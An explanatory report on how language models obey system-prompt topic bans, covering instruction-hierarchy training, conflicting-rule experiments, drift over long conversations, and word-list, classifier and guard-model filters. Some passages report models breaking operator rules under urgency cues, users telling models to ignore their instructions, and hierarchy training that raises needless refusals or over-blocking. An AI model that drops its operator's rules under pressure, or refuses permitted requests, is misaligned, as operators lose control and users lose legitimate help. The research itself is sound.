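Evidence from other models is mixed. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) told nine open models "do not mention X", added up to 1,024 tokens of filler, and measured the probability of X. They report a rebound, in which X is more likely soon after the instruction than after a lot of filler, though OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B showed little or none. Both measurements came after the ban, and a model may be more likely to repeat any word it has just read, so the result doesn't show that a ban is worse than no ban. Mann and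 colleagues also traced the effect in Llama 3 8B to attention in the middle layers, whereas Rana found mostly feed-forward activity in the last layers. The models and measures differ, so both could be right, but nobody has settled the mechanism.

In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect a concept, such as a knife, from the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B. Overall, the signal was strongest when the prompt asked for the concept, weaker when the prompt banned it, and weakest when the prompt left it out. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same order for Claude models told to think, or not to think, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums" while writing a sentence. Banning a concept therefore leaves more of it in the model's processing than not mentioning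 it, though the effect is weaker than in the pink elephant story, where forbidding a thought makes it stronger than inviting it.

### Making the words impossible

The party game Taboo is a good test of negative instructions because it forbids the words a player most wants to use. The player describes a target word for others to guess, without using several related words printed on the card. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) gave 194 Italian cards to two open models, Google's Gemma 3 4B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, and ran the second both with and without a reasoning trace. Each description could have at most 30 words.

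A description counted as compliant if it avoided the forbidden words, other words with the same root, and the target word itself.

| Condition | Gemma 3 4B | GPT-OSS-20B, no reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 34.0% | 24.7% | 34.0% |
| Ban in the prompt | 91.2% | 72.2% | 97.4% |
| Words blocked in advance | 98.5% | 82.5% | 92.3% |
| Words blocked during writing | 96.4% | 82.0% | 87.1% |

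The first row shows that when the models weren't told the forbidden words, they broke the rules of the game on 66% to 75% of the cards. Telling them the words helped a lot. Without reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B used a forbidden word outright in 55% of descriptions without the ban and 16% with it. If naming the words mainly primed the model to say them, the ban would have made it use them more often.

Reasoning removed most of the remaining violations, presumably because the model can try out a description in its working text before committing to one. People who had time to think also did better, following the strict rules 98% of the time, compared with 82% for those who described a card off the cuff. Each figure comes from only about 40 cards.

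In the last two rows, Candussio and colleagues used constrained decoding instead of relying on the model to follow the instruction. When the software picks a token, constrained decoding sets the logit of each forbidden token to minus infinity. This makes the token's probability zero, however high its original logit was. They tried two versions. One blocked a fixed list of tokens before the model began writing. The other checked each word as the model finished it, and went back to replace any that matched the card.

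The fixed list blocked far too many tokens. One card forbids the exclamation "per la miseria", which contains the Italian words for "for" and "the". The software blocked both words, along with every token that looked like the start of a related word, 2,171 tokens in all. Checking finished words avoided this problem.

Yet GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning still failed on more than one card in six. The blocking worked, but almost all the failures were descriptions that gave away the target word. This happened in 17.5% of descriptions, up from 3.1% when the ban was only in the prompt. The target wasn't on the blocked list, and the prompt hadn't told the model to avoid it. With the usual words unavailable, the model became more likely to use the target word. An operator that blocked the word "election" could expect more uses of "ballot" and "vote".

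Blocking the words also let the meaning through. People who read the descriptions guessed the target 38% of the time when the software had blocked the words, but only 23% when the model had just followed the prompt. Candussio and colleagues suggest that blocking pushes the model toward precise paraphrases, while prompting makes it cautious and vague. A Taboo player wants listeners to recognise the subject, whereas a retailer that bans a topic wants the assistant to avoid it. The samples were small, but on this evidence prompting served the retailer's aim better than blocking.

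About 6% of the descriptions written under blocking also drifted into another language, where a list of Italian words is no use.

For Gemma, the researchers also tried to suppress the concepts themselves. They identified patterns of internal activity associated with the forbidden words and steered the model away from them, without telling it about the ban. Only 56% of the descriptions complied, 45% drifted into other languages, and people still guessed the target 31% of the time. This was one crude method on one small model, but it did not provide an easy way to ban ideas rather than words.

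### Larger models and longer conversations

Apart from the Claude models, the models in these experiments are small by the standards of late 2026. Rana did not test larger ones and lists them as an open question.

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) offers the best evidence that stronger models cope better. Vasileva tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus, with up to 12 rules at a time. On average, the models obeyed a rule against using a particular word 98% of the time when it was the only rule, and 90% of the time across all the tests. They almost always obeyed a rule fixing the number of paragraphs when it was the only rule, but only 40% of the time across all the tests. A system prompt usually contains many rules, so it's encouraging for operators that models still usually obey a word ban when they have other rules to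 follow.

These numbers don't contradict Rana's, because the prompts were different. Vasileva's asked for short texts on a topic, where a writer can usually find another word, while in Rana's the forbidden word was the only natural answer. Vasileva also didn't vary how strongly each text called for the forbidden word. A 98% success rate on easily avoided words may be a poor guide for an operator to how well a model will avoid a word the customer has practically asked for.

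A model's habits also affect how well it follows instructions when writing code. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that models followed more than 99% of rules that matched their usual coding style, but did about nine percentage points worse on rules that went against it. The paper suggests that "use X" is easier to follow than "do not use Y" because the second requires the model to suppress something it was about to do.

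Some prohibitions become less effective in long conversations. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave models eight formatting rules and a scripted software debugging session, then asked for a long incident report. Mistral Large 3 followed the rule against bullet points in 73% of reports when the request came at turn 5, but in only 20% when it came at turn 25. It always included the incident number, which another rule required. Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model, broke a rule in only two of 363 trials, so size alone doesn't determine how well a model keeps following the rules.

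Gamage argues that prohibitions lose influence as more text follows them. But Mistral obeyed a ban on the word "however" in 90% to 100% of reports at every length, even though that rule was just as far back. Habit probably explains the difference, since long incident reports lend themselves to bullet points but are easy to write without "however." Breaking the bullet-point ban also leaves bullet points in the conversation for the model to imitate, which Gamage acknowledges may have exaggerated the decline.

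A topic ban is probably more like the bullet-point rule than the ban on "however", because answering a customer's question is about the strongest tendency a chatbot has.

### From a word to a subject

Checking for banned words is a poor way to detect leaks. In response to the question about the governor's race, "The latest polls put the incumbent four points ahead" is a leak, even though it contains neither "election" nor "governor". A filter that blocks the word "election" would let that reply through but block "I can't discuss the election here", which is a good refusal.

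A longer list would catch more leaks, but no list can include every word people might use to discuss a subject. The operator could add "polls", "incumbent" and the candidates' names. The reply "It does look close!" would still get past, because its words concern the election only when they answer a question about it. The longer list would also catch unrelated conversations, such as one in which a customer misspells "curtain poles" as "curtain polls".

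Semantic pressure has no established equivalent for subjects either. It could be measured as the share of replies that would discuss the subject if there were no ban. For the customer's question about the governor's race, that share would be close to 1. The 44% leak rate in Rana's table can't be assumed to apply here, because Rana's prompts called for one word and the right word was forbidden. A shop's chatbot can instead say "I can't help with that, but I can check on an order", and developers train models to give this kind of reply. This should make a topic ban easier to obey. But a chatbot writes whole paragraphs, and every sentence has to stay off the subject. It can refuse and then add a remark about the polls. Nobody can tell from single-word tests which effect is larger.

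Priming probably matters less for direct questions about a banned subject. In Rana's experiment, the forbidden word appeared only in the instruction. When a customer asks about the governor's race, the subject is already in the conversation, and the ban adds one more mention. If naming the subject in the ban does harm, the harm should mainly be unprompted remarks when customers ask about something else, which the leak rate doesn't count.

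Ramnauth and Scassellati come closest to testing this. Their prompts asked for descriptions that might or might not include a particular concept, such as a polar bear in an Arctic environment. The model named the concept in 10% of replies when given no instruction about it, and in none when told "do not mention" it. The second result is uncertain because, according to the methods section, the analyses of conditions that banned the concept excluded replies that named it. If that exclusion applied to this count, the result had to be zero.

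The replies also stayed slightly closer in meaning to the banned concept than replies to prompts that never raised it, by a small but statistically detectable 0.012 on the similarity measure. In one example, a model told not to mention self-harm wrote about crisis management and safety planning instead. Whether that counts as a leak depends on the operator. A furniture retailer wouldn't care if its assistant talked slightly more about civic duty, but a company facing a lawsuit might worry about an assistant that keeps bringing up customer safety.

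Rana proposes naming the forbidden word's category instead of the word itself, as in "Do not mention any cities" instead of "Do not say Paris", but did not test this. A topic ban already has that form, since "Do not discuss the election" names no candidate and no result. Ramnauth and Scassellati tested a ban that described the concept without naming it ("a large white mammal living in arctic regions"), and the replies drifted toward the concept by the same 0.012. Leaving out the name therefore may not be enough if the ban still describes the subject. An allow-list such as "Discuss only orders, products and returns" neither names nor describes the banned subject, and it tells the model what to do instead.

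An allow-list could make a real difference for the lawsuit. If the case is obscure and recent, the model's training data probably doesn't mention it, and the ban may be the model's only source of information about it. With an allow-list, the lawsuit would appear in the model's input only if a customer or a retrieved document mentioned it.

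## What happens when the ban conflicts with the user's request

Even a well-worded ban can conflict with the customer's request. Developers train chatbots to be helpful, and "Who is ahead in the governor's race?" is a clear, harmless question with an obvious helpful answer, but the retailer's system prompt forbids giving it. The instruction hierarchy, which ranks the system prompt above the user's messages, is meant to settle such conflicts in the retailer's favour.

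### How the hierarchy should settle a conflict

OpenAI proposed the hierarchy in 2024 with three levels: system messages, then user messages, then the output of tools. It later added a developer level, where the retailer's ban would sit, between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, OpenAI's paper on a newer way of training the hierarchy, define the current version as a procedure. It starts with B₀, the set of all possible replies, and takes the sources of instructions in order of rank. The instructions from source i allow some set of replies, Cᵢ. Then

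Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't.

The retailer bans any discussion of the election, but answering the customer's question requires saying who is ahead. No reply can satisfy both, so the model should follow the ban and reply with something like "I can't discuss the election here." If the customer instead asks for a one-sentence description of a sofa, the model can and should follow both the ban and the request.

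A language model learns from examples to reply as if it had computed these sets, and developers have changed those examples a good deal since 2024. According to the survey of earlier work in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), the original method trained models on a private collection of synthetic conflicts. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) instead trains models to reason about which instruction takes priority before they answer. Its training set includes ordinary prompts, and another model rewrote half of them so that the user's message contradicts the system prompt.

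Guo and colleagues train a model with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries replies and a reward makes the successful ones more likely. Each exercise has a fixed high-ranking instruction, a gap for a lower-ranking message, and a short program that grades the reply. A second model fills the gap with a conflicting message, testing drafts on the model in training to find one that works. Because a program grades the replies, the rules are simple, such as "Output must be valid JSON" or keeping a password private. One type of exercise, avoiding competitors, is close to a topic ban.

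OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini this way. On an internal test of conflicts between developer and user, its score rose from 83% to 95%.

Training a model to respect the hierarchy can also make it less helpful. Some of the training exercises penalise needless refusals. When the team left those out, the average score for respecting the hierarchy rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness on safety-related requests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. Even with those exercises included, people's preference score for the trained model's style dropped from 46% to 40%.

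*HIPO* (2026) scores each reply separately for compliance with the system prompt and usefulness to the user. If training simply added the two scores, a very useful leak could score higher than an unhelpful refusal. HIPO instead maximises usefulness subject to a minimum level of compliance, and adjusts the weight on compliance during training to keep the model at or above that minimum. However, constraints of this kind normally apply to the average over many replies, so a model could meet the minimum and still leak occasionally.

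### Two rules that cannot both win

One way to test the ranking is to give a model two rules that no reply can satisfy together. Geng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Control Illusion*, used six pairs:

| Conflict | One rule | Its opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Only English | Only French |
| Case | All capitals | All lowercase |
| Length | At least 300 words | Fewer than 50 words |
| Sentences | At least 10 | Fewer than 5 |
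| Keywords | Include "awesome" and "need" | Leave both out |
| Repetition | Use "like" at least five times | Use "like" fewer than two times |

The researchers attached each pair of opposing rules to 100 ordinary writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan. They put one rule in the system prompt and its opposite in the user's message, then swapped the two, which made 1,200 prompts. They also wrote a longer, more natural version of every prompt. The system prompt came in three layouts: the rule alone, the rule with the task repeated, and the rule with the line "You must always follow this constraint".

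The main measure, the primary obedience rate, is the share of replies that satisfied only the system prompt's rule. The other replies satisfied only the user's rule or neither rule. A reply in both English and French counted as satisfying neither.

| Model | Obeyed a rule with no conflict | Obeyed the system prompt's rule, rule alone | Same, with emphasis | Average, all layouts and both versions |
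|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Llama 8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% | 10.1% |
| Llama 70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% | 16.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% | 29.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% | 40.8% |

The first three columns of figures are for the short prompts. All six models could follow the rules, so the low scores reflect the conflict, not a lack of ability. Model size helped little. Llama 70B did only slightly better than Llama 8B, and GPT-4o did worse on average than its smaller version. Emphasis raised every score on the short prompts. Repeating the task in the system prompt, which operators often do when they describe the assistant's job, lowered five of the six scores.

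The models rarely mentioned that the rules clashed. Qwen did so in 0.1% of replies and Llama 70B, which had the highest rate, in 20.3%. When GPT-4o did point out the clash, it almost never followed the user's rule, and about half the time it satisfied neither rule. Geng and colleagues think GPT-4o so rarely followed the user's rule because of OpenAI's hierarchy training.

When the researchers put both rules in the user's message without ranking them, every model favoured lowercase over capitals and more sentences over fewer. Whether a model followed the system prompt therefore depended partly on which rule the prompt contained. The models also tended to leave keywords out, which slightly helps a ban.

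### The cues that did work

Geng and colleagues then tested whether models respond better to social rank than to the system prompt. They put both rules in one user message and attributed one to a CEO and the other to an intern. Other versions paired a paper in *Nature* with a personal blog, or 90% of experts with a minority. The figures below give the share of replies that followed the higher-ranking source's rule, out of those that satisfied exactly one of the two rules.

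| Model | System prompt over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

They conclude that models absorbed social hierarchies from ordinary text and that these now influence behaviour more than the artificial labels "system" and "user".

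The table supports a weaker version of that claim. The researchers swapped the attributions and the order of the rules, so a model that ignored the CEO and intern labels should score about 50%. Qwen's 54% is close to that, and Claude's 32% is hard to read as deference to a CEO. Only the majority cue clearly worked on all three models. The figures in the first column are all below 50%, so the models followed the system prompt's rule less often than the user's. The gap was large for Qwen and Claude, perhaps because the user's message came last and contained the task.

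### From a format to a subject

Geng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only formatting rules in single exchanges. Their results show that, in the models of early 2025, placing an instruction in the system prompt did little by itself to give it priority over a conflicting user request. Topic bans depend on the same priority, but the obedience rates for formatting rules can't be used to estimate how often models obey topic bans.

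*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) divides a task into goals, which are things to accomplish, and constraints, which limit how to accomplish them. When a model asked for a blog post is told both to "write in English" and to "write in French", two constraints conflict, and the model can still write the post by following either one. When the instruction is "Do not discuss the election" and the user asks "Who is ahead?", a constraint conflicts with a goal, and following the constraint leaves the user without an answer.

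A topic ban could be harder to enforce than a formatting rule, because obeying it means not doing what the user asked. It could also be easier, since models have had far more training in declining requests than in refusing to write in French. Most of the retailer's customers also don't know the ban exists, so when they ask about the election, they aren't giving an instruction that contradicts it.

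It is also harder to check whether a model has obeyed a ban on a subject than a ban on a word. In an example from the appendix of *IH-Challenge*, the system prompt bans the word "pixel" and the user asks for its definition. The reply explains at length what a "picture element" is, how it stores colour and how screens arrange millions of them, but it includes the phrase "pixels per inch". That phrase is the only part that violates the ban on the word, whereas the entire reply would violate a ban on the subject. Training with simple, program-graded rules could therefore teach a model to avoid a banned word while discussing the subject freely.

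### Requests that are only partly about the subject

The hierarchy is easiest to apply when the whole message is about the banned subject. Suppose instead that a customer pastes in a delivery notice and asks for a summary. The notice says that deliveries will move to Thursday because a campaign rally will close several roads on Tuesday. The model could summarise everything, leave out the rally, or refuse. The retailer would probably want it to leave out the rally, but a full summary would be harmless and a refusal would be silly.

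Guo and colleagues' procedure doesn't determine whether the model should disregard the request or answer it without the banned topic, because that depends on how the request is divided into instructions. If "summarise this notice" is a single instruction that requires every main point, no reply satisfies both it and the ban, and the model should disregard the request. If the instruction is to say what matters to the customer, "Your delivery moves to Thursday" satisfies both. The same problem arises when a customer asks about a late sofa and the governor's race in one message, because the model has to split the message into instructions before it can rank them.

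Hierarchy training can help with a related problem, in which a model mistakes text it should process for a request. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, the model was told to translate a passage containing a question about a biology experiment. The original Qwen3.5-9B answered the question, while the trained version translated it. But this training teaches the model to apply the higher-ranking instruction to whatever text it receives, and "do not discuss the election", unlike translation, isn't an operation it can perform on a delivery notice.

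Enforcing scope strictly can cause the opposite failure. *Carolina Guide* (2026), which describes an assistant for questions about university policy, reports that strict rules often produce dead-end refusals when a legitimate question contains an out-of-scope term. To address this, the developers had the assistant search for related permitted material and offer the student a reworded question to click on. Rewording is reasonable when a student has mentioned a stray term, but it doesn't help someone whose document discusses the out-of-scope subject.

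The closest figures on how much a document can change a decision come from filters for harmful content. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) compared filters' verdicts with and without the kind of documents that retrieval adds. The documents changed 10.9% of verdicts on users' messages and 8.4% of verdicts on replies, mostly for the worse. A model following a system prompt may do better or worse, but surrounding text evidently affects such judgments even when the question stays the same.

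### Long conversations

The retailer's ban sits at the top of the model's input, and every exchange puts more text between it and the latest question. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarises earlier work that found models drifting from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. The suggested cause, still a hypothesis, is that the system prompt receives less of the model's attention as the conversation grows. Gamage's trials with bullet points showed that the rule and the model's habits matter as well as the distance.

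Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, provide the most detailed measurements. They simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each, using rules that real users had given chatbots, such as "Don't use any pronouns", and tested ten open models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The figures give the average fall in accuracy from the first turn to the last:

| Rules in force | Average fall |
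|---|---|
| One rule from the start | 26% |
| Three rules from the start | 38% |
| Rules added one at a time, up to three | 63% |

Gemini, the best of the eleven models, lost up to 12% with a single rule, but 25% with three rules given at the start and 40% when the three were added over the conversation. Operators who keep adding rules during a conversation risk a similar loss.

When the simulated user replaced a rule with a new one, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, then fell faster than before. This suggests that the models could still follow rules late in a conversation and that a fresh instruction helps. An operator's software could make use of this by repeating the ban after each customer message, though each repetition would also name the banned subject again. Guo and colleagues found that this kind of repetition made GPT-5-Mini more obedient but slightly less capable.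 For the version with hierarchy training, their added safeguards improved obedience little and caused a larger loss of ability, and some made it less obedient.

SEQUOR's rules came from users and concerned style. Canaverde and colleagues deliberately left out rules about content, so models might follow a topic ban in a system prompt for a longer or shorter time than they followed SEQUOR's rules.

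Customer service assistants are a closer comparison in one respect, because they follow an operator's procedure. *IHBench* (2026) tested voice assistants on set workflows and found that in 24 of 26 configurations, performance declined as conversations grew longer. On average, each extra turn lowered the log-odds of completing the task properly by 0.030. At that rate, an assistant that starts with a 90% chance of completing the task properly falls to about 83% after 20 turns. The average decline was steeper for open models, which would fall to about 76% from the same start over the same number of turns, than for closed models, which would fall to about 87%. Two OpenAI models, GPT Realtime 2 and GPT Realtime 1.5, showed no decline, so the decline isn't inevitable.

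*Drift No More?* (2025) disputes the idea that drift grows without end. It models drift away from the goal as a random process that settles around a stable level. If that is right, an operator needs to know that level, because a 2% leak rate might be tolerable but a 30% rate would not be. Drift in long conversations is also less of a problem for a furniture shop, where many customers will have left long before turn 50, than for a general-purpose assistant that people talk to for hours.

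### One rule among dozens

The ban is rarely alone in the system prompt. The retailer's prompt might also specify a friendly tone, a returns policy, a maximum length and what to do about complaints. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write short essays under 10 to 160 rules at once. Five were always present, including a word range and an exact closing sentence, and the rest required or prohibited particular words. These are the shares of essays that obeyed every rule:

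| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

The collapse is less severe for any one rule, because an essay fails if it breaks even one, and 40 rules give it more chances to fail than 10. If every rule were equally hard and failures were independent, Sonnet 5's figures would mean that it obeyed each rule 99.4% of the time when there were 10 and 96.5% when there were 40. A particular rule, such as the ban, would then be broken in 3.5% of essays instead of 0.6%, about six times as often, while 76% of the essays with 40 rules broke at least one.

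The rules weren't equally hard, so this is only a rough guide. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier tests in which adding instructions also changes the mix of instructions and the difficulty of the task. In Eliav's test, the five fixed rules were harder than the word rules and made up half of the set of 10 but only an eighth of the set of 40. The typical rule therefore got easier as the list grew, but the models still did worse.

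Moving 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message didn't reliably improve compliance. Compliance rose for two models, fell for two and showed no clear difference for Sonnet 5. Nothing in these prompts conflicted, so the hierarchy didn't apply. The prompts also included no request to break a rule, whereas a customer who asks about the governor's race is in effect making one.

### Do newer models solve this?

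The models tested in *Control Illusion* are old, and the newest models handle direct conflicts far better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a 99.99% success rate on its instruction-hierarchy evaluations, which OpenAI now considers saturated. If the retailer's assistant runs on Astra and a customer tells it to ignore its instructions, it will almost certainly decline.

Those evaluations cover users who try to override higher-ranking instructions, and they come from the same automated testing programme that OpenAI uses in training. They don't measure whether the model recognises a banned topic when an ordinary customer, who isn't trying to override anything, asks about road closures or who will win on Tuesday. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, says that Astra follows longer instructions better than earlier models but can also be more sensitive to information in its context,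 and that unclear or conflicting guidance may cause it to stop work early. A vaguely worded ban might therefore cause more over-blocking instead of more leaks.

Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that safety instructions in the Claude.ai system prompt further improved the model's handling of harmful requests, in both single exchanges and long conversations. Those instructions reinforce what Anthropic already trains Claude to do, whereas a ban on discussing an election requires the model to withhold help that its training otherwise encourages.

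A more realistic test gives lower scores. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) introduced RealGuardrails, which draws on system prompts from public chatbots in OpenAI's GPT Store and Hugging Face's HuggingChat. Its 239 handwritten cases include both requests that conflict with the system prompt and requests that don't. GPT-5-Mini scored 82% on these cases before the *IH-Challenge* training and 89% after it, so it still failed about one in nine. GPT-5-Mini is well behind Astra, but operators often choose small models like it for customer service because they are cheap.

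Small open models had even more room to improve in October 2026. Chen and colleagues measured how much of their performance two models kept when instructions conflicted, and trained them on artificial exercises in which the system prompt and the user each gave an instruction for processing the other's text. The training raised the share kept by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points for Gemma 4 12B, with little change in ordinary ability. Gains that large mean the original models lost a lot of performance when instructions conflicted.

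Ordinary pressure also still works on many models. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested 12 models as workplace assistants for employees who wanted help that would break a regulation. Saying the matter was urgent lowered compliance with the regulation, and in eight of the 12 models it did so even when the system prompt explicitly required the model to follow the rules. NPR's reporters used much the same cue when they told five chatbots that a voter was in a hurry.

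## How filters decide whether a message is on the banned topic

A filter only classifies a message or reply as on or off the banned topic, whereas the chatbot's model has to weigh a hurried customer's request against the retailer's ban while it writes a reply. Operators filter with lists of forbidden words, classifiers trained on examples, or guard models, which are language models that read a written description of the ban.

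### Word lists

A word list is the simplest filter. The software blocks any text that contains a string on the list. This takes almost no computing time, and the operator can always find out which entry caused a block.

In late November 2024, users found that ChatGPT could not say "David Mayer". When people asked who he was, ChatGPT began an answer, stopped partway, erased the text and showed an error message, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024). 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that the name ended the chat wherever it appeared in the prompt, and that the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, also broke the chatbot. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) listed three more names (Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza) and attributed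 the errors to a hard-coded filter on the model's output.

The erased text shows a weakness of output filters in chatbots that display a reply while the model is still writing it. The filter can't detect a name until the model has written it, and by then the user has read the beginning of the answer. To hide a leak completely, the operator has to hold back the reply until the check is finished, which makes the chatbot feel slower.

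OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had flagged the name David Mayer by mistake, and it unblocked the name. It didn't explain the other blocked names. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely claimed he had been imprisoned for bribery, and Ars Technica thinks the filter on his name may date from the settlement of that dispute. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* dismissed this explanation as speculation, and Ars Technica's reporter disputed that criticism. The explanation is plausible for Hood but weaker as a general rule, since ChatGPT would still discuss Mark Walters, a radio host who had sued OpenAI for defamation.

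The list missed messages it may have been meant to stop and blocked harmless ones. Many people guessed that it was meant to cover David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family, yet ChatGPT answered questions about "David de Rothschild". A teacher with a student named David Mayer, however, could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. Ars Technica expected the filter to stop ChatGPT from answering questions about the Ars Technica article on the block, because the article contained the names. The block also applied only to ChatGPT, so developers who used the same models through OpenAI's API were not affected.

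A person at least has a name to put on the list, whereas no list can cover every way of talking about an election.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns the banned topic from examples. People label thousands of messages as on or off topic, and training adjusts the weights of a small model until its output mostly matches their labels. The model then gives each new message a score between 0 and 1, and the software blocks the message if the score is above a threshold the operator chose.

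Suppose a classifier for the retailer's election ban produces these scores:

| Message | Score |
|---|---|
| "Who is ahead in the governor's race?" | 0.98 |
| "Will Tuesday's rally delay my delivery?" | 0.55 |
| "Which of these two sofas gets your vote?" | 0.20 |
| "Is it going to be close?" | 0.10 |

A threshold of 0.5 blocks the first two messages, although the second is an ordinary delivery question. Raising it to 0.6 fixes that mistake. But if the last customer has just been talking about the governor's race, her question is on the banned topic too, and a threshold low enough to catch it would also block the other three. In that case no threshold sorts all four correctly, and the operator can only choose which mistakes to accept.

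The choice depends on what each mistake costs. If the score p is an accurate probability that the message is on topic, letting the message through has an expected cost of p × L, where L is the cost of a leak. (This assumes that the model would answer it.) Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B, where B is the cost of turning away a legitimate customer. Blocking is cheaper when

p > B / (B + L).

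The threshold should be 0.5 if a leak and a wrongly blocked message are equally bad, and 0.1 if a leak is nine times as bad. Scores are often not accurate probabilities, so an operator has to test several thresholds on real messages.

A classifier of this kind infers its rule from what the blocked examples have in common and how they differ from the allowed ones, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. It is never given the rule itself. If all the election examples concern candidates, the classifier may miss a question about a ballot measure. It is fast and cheap to run, but changing the rule requires new examples and more training, which is a serious drawback for news subjects that change daily.

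### Guard models

A guard model takes both the rule and the text to be checked as input. OpenAI released two open-weight models for this purpose in October 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. The operator supplies a written policy along with the text, which can be a message, a reply or a whole conversation. The model writes out its reasoning, then classifies the text under the policy. The operator's software determines what happens next.

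OpenAI says the policy doesn't have to concern safety, and gives examples such as a video game forum that wants to find posts about cheating. The retailer's policy might be: "Questions about candidates, polls, voting or results are on topic. Questions about deliveries and opening hours are off topic, even if an election is the reason for them." This covers the customer who asked about Tuesday's rally, and the retailer can quickly edit it if another case comes up.

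The wording of the policy matters a great deal. Pal and colleagues found that the same filter model caught more out-of-scope messages with a reworded allow-list.

Guard models aren't always more accurate. OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. In one internal test, OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted a result as correct only if the model matched the reference labels on every policy. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives these results:

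| Model | Correct on all policies |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, the model before guard training | 32.5% |

These scores are lower than the accuracy on each policy, because one mistake on any policy makes the whole result count as wrong. If there were five policies and the errors were independent, 46.3% overall would mean about 86% on each. The training clearly helped, and the small guard model did as well as GPT-5 Thinking, a much larger general-purpose model. Still, an operator with a dozen topic bans shouldn't expect one guard model to apply them all correctly to every message.

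The reasoning can help an operator see why a policy produces wrong decisions, but OpenAI warns that the reasoning may include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy. Guard models are also slow and use a lot of computing power. In some 2025 launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of total computing power for safety reasoning.

### Why half the blocks can be mistakes

Three numbers describe the errors of any type of filter. Recall is the share of on-topic messages that the filter blocks. The false-positive rate, which measures over-blocking, is the share of off-topic messages that it blocks. Precision is the share of blocked messages that are on topic.

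Suppose a retailer receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 10,000 are about the election. Its input filter has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| | About the election | About something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 9,500 | 9,900 | 19,400 |
| Let through | 500 | 980,100 | 980,600 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

The filter misses only 500 election messages, but it wrongly blocks 9,900 messages on other topics. Its precision is 9,500 / 19,400, or 49%, so about half its blocks are mistakes. A 1% error rate produces this many wrong blocks because there are 99 times as many messages on other topics as there are election messages.

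If r is the recall, f the false-positive rate and s the share of messages on the banned topic, then

precision = r × s / (r × s + f × (1 − s)).

Precision therefore changes with the news, even when the filter stays the same:

| Share of messages about the election | Correct blocks per million messages | Wrong blocks per million messages | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
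| 10% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |

A filter that works well in the last week of a campaign could do badly the following spring, when fewer messages are on topic and almost all the messages it blocks could be from ordinary customers. If 1% of messages are on topic, the retailer would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1% for nine out of ten blocks to be correct.

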